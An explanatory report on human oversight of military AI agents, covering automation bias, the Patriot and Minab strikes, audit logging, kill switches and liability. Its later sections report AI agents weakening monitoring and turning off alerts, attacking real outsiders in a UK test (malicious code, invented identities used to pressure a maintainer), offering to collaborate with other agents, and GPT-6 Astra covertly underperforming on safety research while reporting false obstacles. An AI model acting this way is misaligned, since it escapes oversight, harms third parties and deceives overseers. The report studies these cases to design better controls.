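People who work with a reliable machine often trust it more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. An officer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. The opposite tendency, "algorithm aversion", is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew disregarded correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system.

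A 2016 review found that people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Human approval may therefore become a weaker check as agents improve. If the air base agent makes one bad request in 1,000 and the officer handles 100 a day, a bad one arrives about every ten days. An officer who approves everything unread will look very efficient and be right 99.9% of the time.

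### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide, and they fired.

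The British inquiry attributed the accident to several factors, ranging from the computer's classification criteria to the routing of aircraft (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*). The battery's crew had almost nothing to check the computer against. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had apparently failed. The inquiry also found that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning without a link to other units, because its communications equipment was unavailable (FlightGlobal, 2004).

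Training made the crew less likely to question the computer. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, notes that the Army taught Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded.

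The crew could in theory have held fire, but they believed a missile was coming at them. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that they had followed their self-defence rules of engagement. US investigators agreed and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Human approval failed to prevent the shootdown even though the crew did roughly what the Army had taught them.

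On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The officers thought they could still decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance and concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also found that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. A greater role for operators might have saved the F/A-18 but probably not the Tornado, because the Patriot crew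 that shot it down did make the decision, using the same wrong information as the computer.

### Experiments on advice from AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task similar to the Patriot crew's:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's, and practised five times with feedback.
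2. In each of ten further rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.
4. Participants who had received advice could keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge of and experience with AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds.

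Some of the advice was right, so some of these changes were improvements. The experiment therefore shows who relies on AI more, but it does not directly show who is more likely to be misled by it.

Kahn and colleagues looked at that more directly in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages seem to be out of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such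 as age and practice scores.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas this description made little difference to the young people in the public sample. This suggests that approvers with some training can use an agent's test record if someone shows it to them.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. About half of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice, and 229 of them count as rejections because the cadet didn't change their answer. In many of these trials, the cadet had presumably already identified the aircraft correctly.

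The comparison suggests that military training may help, but doesn't prove that training made the difference. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets volunteered. Nobody in the experiment was tired, under fire or had already handled many requests that day. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer approving an agent's action usually sees the agent's proposal first, which makes independent judgement harder.

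### One target every 86 seconds

The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested human approval on a far larger scale. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets, but it does not attack by itself. People review the targets it recommends.

Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

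A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds across the whole force, but this rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target. If 100 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each could have spent 2.4 hours on each of its targets. The first day's targets came from a long-standing list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, so staff could also have done much of the review before the war. After the tenth day the pace fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day, but staff then had to find and check new ones, so they may have had less time to review each target.

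The evidence that reviews were rushed comes from people's accounts rather than from the rate itself. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says operators had "exceedingly small" windows for review. But *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight as still unclear. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to publish how long each reviewer spent on each target and what they looked at.

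### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which was hit by two American Tomahawk missiles. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 168, most of them children. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall was built between the two between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The school also had its own website.

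The most detailed account of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with officials who took part in it. They describe a series of missed chances:

- An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
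- The site went into Maven still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and became a recommended target for the first day.
- Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this.
- No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut a number of these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one.

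The parties disagree about how much to blame AI. The officials list over-reliance on it among the causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the stale data, and RUSI also calls the strike a human error. UN investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

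The accounts of the cause are mostly compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, and reliance on Maven helps explain why nobody caught it later. Analysts, lawyers and commanders normally review a strike in advance, but if they all worked from the same entry, they had no independent information and in effect repeated one check. Military Times reports that Maven also used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, so even the lawyers may have started from text the system produced.

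In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. They would learn little from a "yes" unless the Pentagon also explained what that person had checked the target against.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of the investigation it began in March, although officials had described it as all but complete for several months. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to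 the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the Pentagon could still withhold the report by saying that the investigation continues.

### A person at every step

Officials disagree about whether people can approve everything agents do. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human "has always to be in the loop". MeriTalk (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted agencies could keep a human in the loop after staff cuts and with little contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, with narrow permissions and continuous monitoring.

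Both work for civilian agencies, but the Pentagon has the same problem. It told Bloomberg, in a statement carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This leaves open which decisions are critical and who approves the rest.

Bursts of requests are harder to staff than a steady flow. Suppose agents make 200 requests in one minute, each to isolate a different computer. Five analysts, each spending two minutes per request, would need 80 minutes to answer them all. At ten seconds per request, they would need under seven minutes, but an analyst can't learn much about a computer in ten seconds.

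Rojas is probably right about routine, reversible work. For actions such as missile strikes, a shortage of reviewers is a reason to carry out fewer of them or hire more reviewers. The Pentagon also partly caused the shortage at Central Command by cutting the team.

### When waiting costs lives

Waiting for approval can also kill people. The Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. If a crew had stopped to consult headquarters, one of those missiles might have hit a crowded base. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

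The argument is strong when a missile is already in the air, but much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. The planners of the first day's attack wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and doing so may have saved American lives. But dropping one doubtful site from a list of 1,000 would hardly have weakened it.

Acting quickly on wrong information can also put troops in danger. CNN reported in September that AI-produced intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, the mistake became clear only after American forces had moved to force an inspection of the ship. One source said the incident had nearly started a war.

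### Remedies

If people can't carefully approve every action, a command can use their time in other ways:

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A person checks a random share of actions afterwards | Most mistakes have already done their harm |
| Approval above a threshold | A person approves only actions with high stakes or weak evidence | If the system underestimates the stakes, nobody looks |
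| Second independent reviewer | Another person checks the action using different sources | It takes more staff |
| Forced delay | Nobody may approve an action until a set time has passed | It is dangerous in an emergency |
| Advance approval of a class | A commander approves every action that meets set conditions | Something unexpected may meet the conditions |

Minab is the best evidence for a second reviewer. The 2019 analyst noticed the changes, and anyone could have found the school's website. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad targets and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). However, it is unclear whether a civilian-harm specialist would have caught the mistake.

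Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has caught some anomalies. But if it searches only Maven's own data, it would miss a warning stored elsewhere, like the 2019 note.

Research on automation bias also supports independent checks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A phone call to the squadron is therefore a better check than a paragraph from the air base agent on why the server should go down. An easy improvement might be to have the officer record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, as the participants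 in both experiments did.

The case for sampling is mainly statistical, as with the random checks on a promoted agent, but sampling catches few individual mistakes. If agents take 1,000 actions a day and 10 are wrong, a person who checks 5% of the actions will miss more than nine of the mistakes on average. Sampling suits actions that someone can reverse, but a command needs to check the results of every strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a human or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

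Armed forces have long used thresholds, sending strikes with more expected casualties to more senior officers. But a threshold based on expected civilian deaths might not have helped in Minab, because the database listed the school as a military site. A better rule would also depend on the age of the evidence, requiring a new review of any target whose last confirmed review was more than a year ago, however low the harm estimate.

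The Tornado case gives some support for delay. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Against a real missile, the same pause might have killed the crew. In Minab the database entry had been wrong for about nine years, so another hour would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image.

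Aegis and the Patriot rely on advance approval, the only one of these remedies fast enough to stop a missile. It went wrong with the Tornado because the Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado matched them as it came down to land. The British inquiry wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Before approving a class of actions, a commander should have someone test the conditions against recordings of friendly and civilian traffic.

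None of these remedies gives people the freedom to refuse. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense*, an opinion column, considers a commander who ignores an AI's advice and then loses a battle. Punishing that commander would teach others to follow the AI blindly. Reprimanding a duty officer for delaying a harmless shutdown would have the same effect.

A command can test whether its officers still refuse bad requests. Airports test security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, and a command could similarly plant wrong requests among an agent's real ones. Software would block the planted requests from running even if an officer approved them. If officers approve 15 out of 20 planted requests, they catch only about a quarter of such mistakes. The command should then give them fewer requests and better information, or reduce what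 the agent may ask to do.

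## Monitoring agents and withdrawing their authority

An officer who approves a request sees one action at a time. Someone must also watch for trouble in the actions that don't require approval, and be able to stop the agent. American agencies have monitored people with security clearances in this way for about 15 years, with mixed results.

### Insider threat programmes

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from military networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. The authorities found out because Manning told an online acquaintance, who reported it. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with access to classified networks to set up insider threat programmes and created a task force to write common standards.

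The standards, which followed in 2012, require each agency to monitor what people do on its classified networks. Its analysts must also be able to combine those records with personnel, security and counterintelligence files. A later directive requires the monitoring software to capture keystrokes, screenshots, the content of emails and chats, and the movements of a file even after someone renames it. The agency must be able to trace each record to a specific person. If someone prints 200 pages at night, for example, the software might raise an alert, and an analyst would check whether that person has just resigned or run into debt.

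The order did not stop Edward Snowden, whose copying looked like an administrator's ordinary work, or Jack Teixeira, whose printing nobody monitored.

Much of this method doesn't carry over to AI agents. An agent usually doesn't use a keyboard, and it never resigns or gets into debt. It may open 5,000 files in an hour as part of a normal job, so a threshold set for people would trigger constant false alarms. But many agents have narrow jobs, which makes odd behaviour easier to define. For example, an agent that sorts maintenance requests has no reason to open any personnel files.

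### What the record has to contain

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners want organisations to log an agent's prompts, tool calls, use of memory, reasoning and actions, along with any change to its identity or privileges. Suppose the duty officer approved the air base agent's request to shut down the flight-planning server at two in the morning, and a squadron lost its work. To reconstruct what happened, investigators would need at least these six entries:

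| Part of the record | Example | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Maintenance agent 14, its model version, working for Sergeant Diaz | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Instruction | "Free up server capacity before morning" | Whether anyone asked for a shutdown |
| Source material | A usage log that ended at midnight | Why the agent reported that nobody was using the server |
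| Approval | Duty officer, 02:05:58, with the text on the officer's screen | What the officer knew |
| Tool call | Shut down the flight-planning server, 02:06:11 | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Server stopped at 02:06:14, 11 users disconnected | What the command did |

The cause here is the source material, a usage log that was two hours old. Without that entry, investigators might blame the model or the officer, or suspect sabotage.

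Investigators can't tell from one rerun whether an agent would usually repeat an action, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. If the record is complete, they can restart the agent from a chosen moment many times in a simulation and count how often it makes the same choice.

### Logs an agent can't change

The Five Eyes agencies advise keeping agents in isolated areas "with no write access to logs". Otherwise someone could ask an agent to delete its own record, as the malicious employee did with the firewall logs. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI has found cases in which its agents weakened an internal monitoring system. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should therefore write the record and send it to a separate server that the agent has no credentials for.

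A dishonest administrator could still alter the record. One defence is to give every entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

**hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)**

H is a function whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The administrator could hide the edit by recalculating those fingerprints, so the unit should send a copy of the latest fingerprint to another organisation every few minutes.

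Fingerprints can expose an altered entry but not an action that was never recorded. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's tools may operate outside the organisation's monitoring. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. If the flight-planning server's own log shows a shutdown that is missing from the agent's record, something has bypassed the recording software.

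### Too many records to read

Agent logs grow quickly because the software usually resends the model the whole history at each step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 words, the inputs total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million words, of which only 100,000 are new. Saving only the new words at each step solves the storage problem, but someone still has to search those 100,000 words for the ones that matter.

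Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests of its models found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Staff found that set seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer.

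Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for its Claude model to review. At five minutes each, those would have taken more than 400 people a year to read. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using a model to review the logs was probably the only practical option, but it has the same weakness as a two-person rule applied to two similar agents.

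When an agent uses sub-agents, the record of its work is split across their logs. If an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those does the same, one request produces 40 logs. The Five Eyes agencies describe a wrong payment that results from many small decisions by different agents, none of which looks like the cause. They recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. It would also help if every sub-agent had to label its entries with a shared job number and the name of the agent that started it.

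An agent's log on a classified network is itself classified, because it contains whatever the agent read. The log falls under every compartment the agent entered, and few reviewers may have access to all of them. A unit that wants someone to review its agents' logs therefore has to limit what those agents read.

### Shutting down an agent

Suppose a supply agent reads a document with planted instructions and starts cancelling fuel orders. A complete shutdown has five steps:

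1. Detection. The agent normally cancels two orders a day. It cancels 30 in a minute, which triggers an alert.
2. Suspension. The software around the model stops carrying out its tool calls and holds any that are waiting. It keeps the agent's memory and working text as evidence.
3. Cancelled credentials. An administrator revokes the agent's certificate and tokens, which stops it even if an attacker controls the software that was supposed to suspend it. Some servers accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, so the administrator also has to end the agent's open sessions.
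4. Stopped sub-agents. Two sub-agents are still cancelling orders from another server with their own credentials. The administrator finds them through the registry of agents and stops them as well, along with any jobs the agent scheduled for later.
5. Reversed actions. Staff work through the log from the newest action to the oldest, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. They can reinstate most orders, but a supplier may already have sold some of the fuel.

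Detecting agents' misconduct can take far longer than stopping it. In a UK AI Security Institute test, agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in several such incidents in 2026 "was that they weren't being monitored".

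The same test showed why the fourth step has to cover more than the programs still running. One agent left public messages that offered to work with other agents and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

Sub-agents are easier to stop if each one has to renew its permission every 30 seconds through the agent that started it. If that agent stops, its sub-agents stop within half a minute. The drawback for a ship or a forward base is that a lost connection would stop them too.

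Many organisations can't yet do all this quickly. According to MeriTalk, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate told a conference in December 2026 that current deployments lack separate identities for agents, a clear view of what they do, and a fast way to disable them. Appgate has an interest in drawing attention to the problem because it is developing an automatic kill switch. But even OpenAI told two members of Congress around the start of September that it was still developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

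### What an agent can do in two minutes

The damage before a shutdown depends on how many agents are running, how fast they act and how long the response takes:

**Actions before the stop = agents × actions per second × seconds until the stop**

At one action every two seconds, a single agent takes 0.5 × 120 = 60 actions while an analyst spends two minutes reading an alert and deciding what to do. Twenty agents at the same rate take 1,200:

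| What stops the agents | Time | One agent | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic rule | 2 seconds | 1 action | 20 actions |
| An analyst at a screen | 2 minutes | 60 | 1,200 |
| An administrator called at home | 30 minutes | 900 | 18,000 |
| A daily check | Up to 24 hours | 43,200 | 864,000 |

Two minutes is optimistic because it assumes the analyst sees the alert at once and isn't handling another. Slowing the agents is often easier than speeding up the analyst. If the agents shared a limit of five cancellations an hour, like the limit for isolating laptops, they could cancel at most five fuel orders in those two minutes. The Five Eyes agencies recommend rate limits partly for this reason. A rate limit doesn't help when a single action can cause serious harm, so those actions still need approval beforehand.

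### Stopping an agent by mistake

Suppose another agent schedules fuel trucks for a forward base. A storm closes a road at three in the morning, and the agent changes 40 routes in ten minutes. This pattern is new to the monitoring software, which shuts the agent down. The new routes were correct, but the shutdown leaves half the trucks with the old schedule and half with the new one, and nobody is awake to sort it out.

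Constant monitoring often stops agents by mistake, even if each check is very reliable. If software checks 500 agents once a minute, it makes 720,000 checks a day. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks, it would wrongly stop about seven agents every day.

MeriTalk reports one remedy, which is to keep a person in charge of shutting down systems that a mission depends on. This prevents some wrongful shutdowns, but it also makes the agents that can do the most damage the slowest to stop.

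The Five Eyes agencies advise that an agent should, by default, stop and ask a person when it is unsure. This conflicts here with their advice that a system should keep some of its functions running when others fail. For an agent that drafts reports, stopping is nearly always safe. For the fuel agent, it would be better to block further route changes, keep the trucks moving on the last complete schedule and alert an officer. Someone has to choose between these responses for each agent before it goes into use, because the monitoring software can't determine what the mission needs.

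More people should have the power to stop an agent than to restart it. On an American military firing range, anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire, but only the people running the range can let firing resume. The same rule would let a junior analyst suspend an agent without first proving that something was wrong.

### The July 2026 test

Monitoring agents and withdrawing their authority matter less if agents reliably keep to their limits. In one of the best-documented cases in which they did not, the UK AI Security Institute asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, gave them internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

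In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and the institute. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

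The institute's setup is part of the explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some task descriptions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then restarted the model many times from a point just before it submitted the code, with every tool simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section forbidding the attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

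The models differed widely. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models between 0% and 13%, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer models don't always do better, and tests by different organisations can even rank the same two models in opposite order:

| Simulated test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
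|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model went beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute: the model completed an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first row comes from OpenAI, which built its test after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The second comes from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, which adds that Astra's rate fell substantially when researchers stated explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. A command that used only one of these tests to choose its model could easily pick the wrong one.

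The July test is weak evidence about the staff agents on GenAI.mil, because nobody asks them to break into anything. It is much more relevant to agents that attack networks or look for weaknesses in them. Such agents get difficult targets and hacking tools, and they may have fewer safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that approved cyber defenders receive Mythos 5 without the safety filters built into its public counterpart. The test shows that a commander can't rely on an agent to recognise where the exercise ends, though it can't establish how often a military agent would go out of bounds.

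### Work that an agent quietly leaves undone

An agent can also fail to do its job without exceeding its permissions. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without telling anyone. Staff had noticed in August that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

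The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, describes an OpenAI test that used pairs of technically identical coding tasks. Researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

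The gap was still 5 percentage points after the researchers removed every case in which Astra openly refused. It fell to 0.75 points only when they removed every case in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, but has not established the cause. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admission that its monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the sessions where staff had noticed it.

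No access rule would catch this, because the agent does nothing forbidden. Military tasks such as choosing targets or searching private messages could plausibly raise similar doubts in a model. An agent told to check a list of targets for schools could skip half of them without reporting it, and its log would show no violations. OpenAI's experiment covered only coding tasks and one model, so it doesn't show that this happens in military work. But GenAI.mil includes versions of ChatGPT, so a flaw of this kind could reach military users through a routine update.

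A command could run a similar experiment by giving an agent pairs of matching tasks, one labelled as targeting and the other as logistics, and grading both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%, it would have to grade about 490 independent tasks under each label. An ordinary user who sees a few disappointing results cannot tell whether the agent was reluctant or the task was difficult.

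### The Army's clean record

Lieutenant General Eubank, by contrast, said that none of Army Cyber Command's agents has strayed. His statement is the only one of the three pieces of evidence that comes from agents on a real military network. He credited the command's "tight framework" and said that its agents are "only allowed to do so much", DefenseScoop reported. The clean record may therefore show that narrow permissions work, but it is weak evidence of what the same agents would do with wider ones.

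It also depends on how much the command would notice. If agents strayed k times, and reviewers had a chance d of catching each case, the chance that they caught none is:

**(1 − d)ᵏ**

If a command has five incidents and its reviewers have a 20% chance of catching each, the chance that they miss all five and the record looks clean is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The Army's reviewers may well do much better than 20%, since people check the agents' work daily and the jobs are narrow. To let outsiders judge, the command could publish the share of the agents' actions that people check, or plant a few violations in the logs and report how many its reviewers found.

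## Who answers for what an agent does

Logs can show what an agent did, but an agent can't stand trial or pay damages, so people or institutions have to answer for it. Answering can mean four things:

- explaining what happened and why
- accepting discipline or criminal punishment
- compensating the people harmed
- correcting the system so that it doesn't happen again.

These duties often fall to different people, and sometimes to nobody. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike and later called it a mistake. An Air Force general reviewed the strike and found no breach of the law, and the Pentagon punished no one. The government offered the relatives payments, and the defence secretary later ordered new measures to reduce civilian harm.

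People made the decisions in that strike. When an agent makes some of the decisions, it is harder to find anyone who deserves punishment, but someone can still explain what happened and correct the system.

### The user and the authorising official

The user is whoever gave the agent its task. For American service members, the most relevant rule is Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers disobeying orders and neglecting duties. To convict someone of neglect, prosecutors must prove that the person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and carelessly or deliberately failed to carry it out. A sergeant who lets an agent change medical systems despite a standing order against it could be guilty. If no order covered agents and nobody had taught the sergeant the agents' limits, the case would be weak. The code doesn't normally apply to civil servants or contractors'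 staff, but their employers can dismiss them.

Authorising officials formally accept a system's risk, but under Pentagon guidance they don't answer for its model's performance. To blame an official, investigators would probably have to show that the official skipped a required assessment or ignored a known weakness.

### The commander and the knowledge test

A commander can be guilty of neglect too, for example by deploying an agent without the required tests. Under "command responsibility", a commander can also be guilty of a subordinate's war crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, applies when a commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Britain, Australia and Brazil have joined the treaty. The United States has not, though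 it accepts command responsibility in principle.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits agents badly because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. An agent can't form criminal intent, so if no human subordinate committed a crime either, there may be nothing for the commander to be responsible for.

The knowledge test is also hard to meet. In 2004 appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal ruled in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, that carelessness was not enough. The commander must have had information that gave notice of crimes, and knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" did not count. Malik, Nayak and colleagues conclude in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) that knowing what an autonomous system could do would not meet this test. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but they caution that a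 fast system may give no warning before the harm occurs.

That is true of a first incident. Once an agent has attacked one wrong target, its commander has a specific warning and would find it much harder to defend leaving the agent's limits unchanged.

The standard for judging a commander is currently the same whether or not AI was involved, according to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the doctrine will have to change.

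### The developer and the supplier

People harmed by an agent may be unable to sue the government, which may leave the supplier as the only defendant. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits against the United States, but not over combat activities or policy judgements that the law leaves to officials. Service members generally can't sue the government over injuries connected with their service.

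Suppliers have a defence of their own, from the 1988 case *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

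The supplier of a commercial AI model will probably struggle to meet the first condition, since no official specifies how the model should behave in each situation. The defence is more plausible for a particular design choice that the military ordered, such as removing a confirmation step.

On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor*. A Fluor employee had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016, and Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, accused the company of negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* explains that the question was whether the law's exception for combat activities also shields a contractor that broke its contract and military orders. The court let the suit go ahead by six votes to three. Plaintiffs can now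 try to show that a contractor's actions differed from what the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

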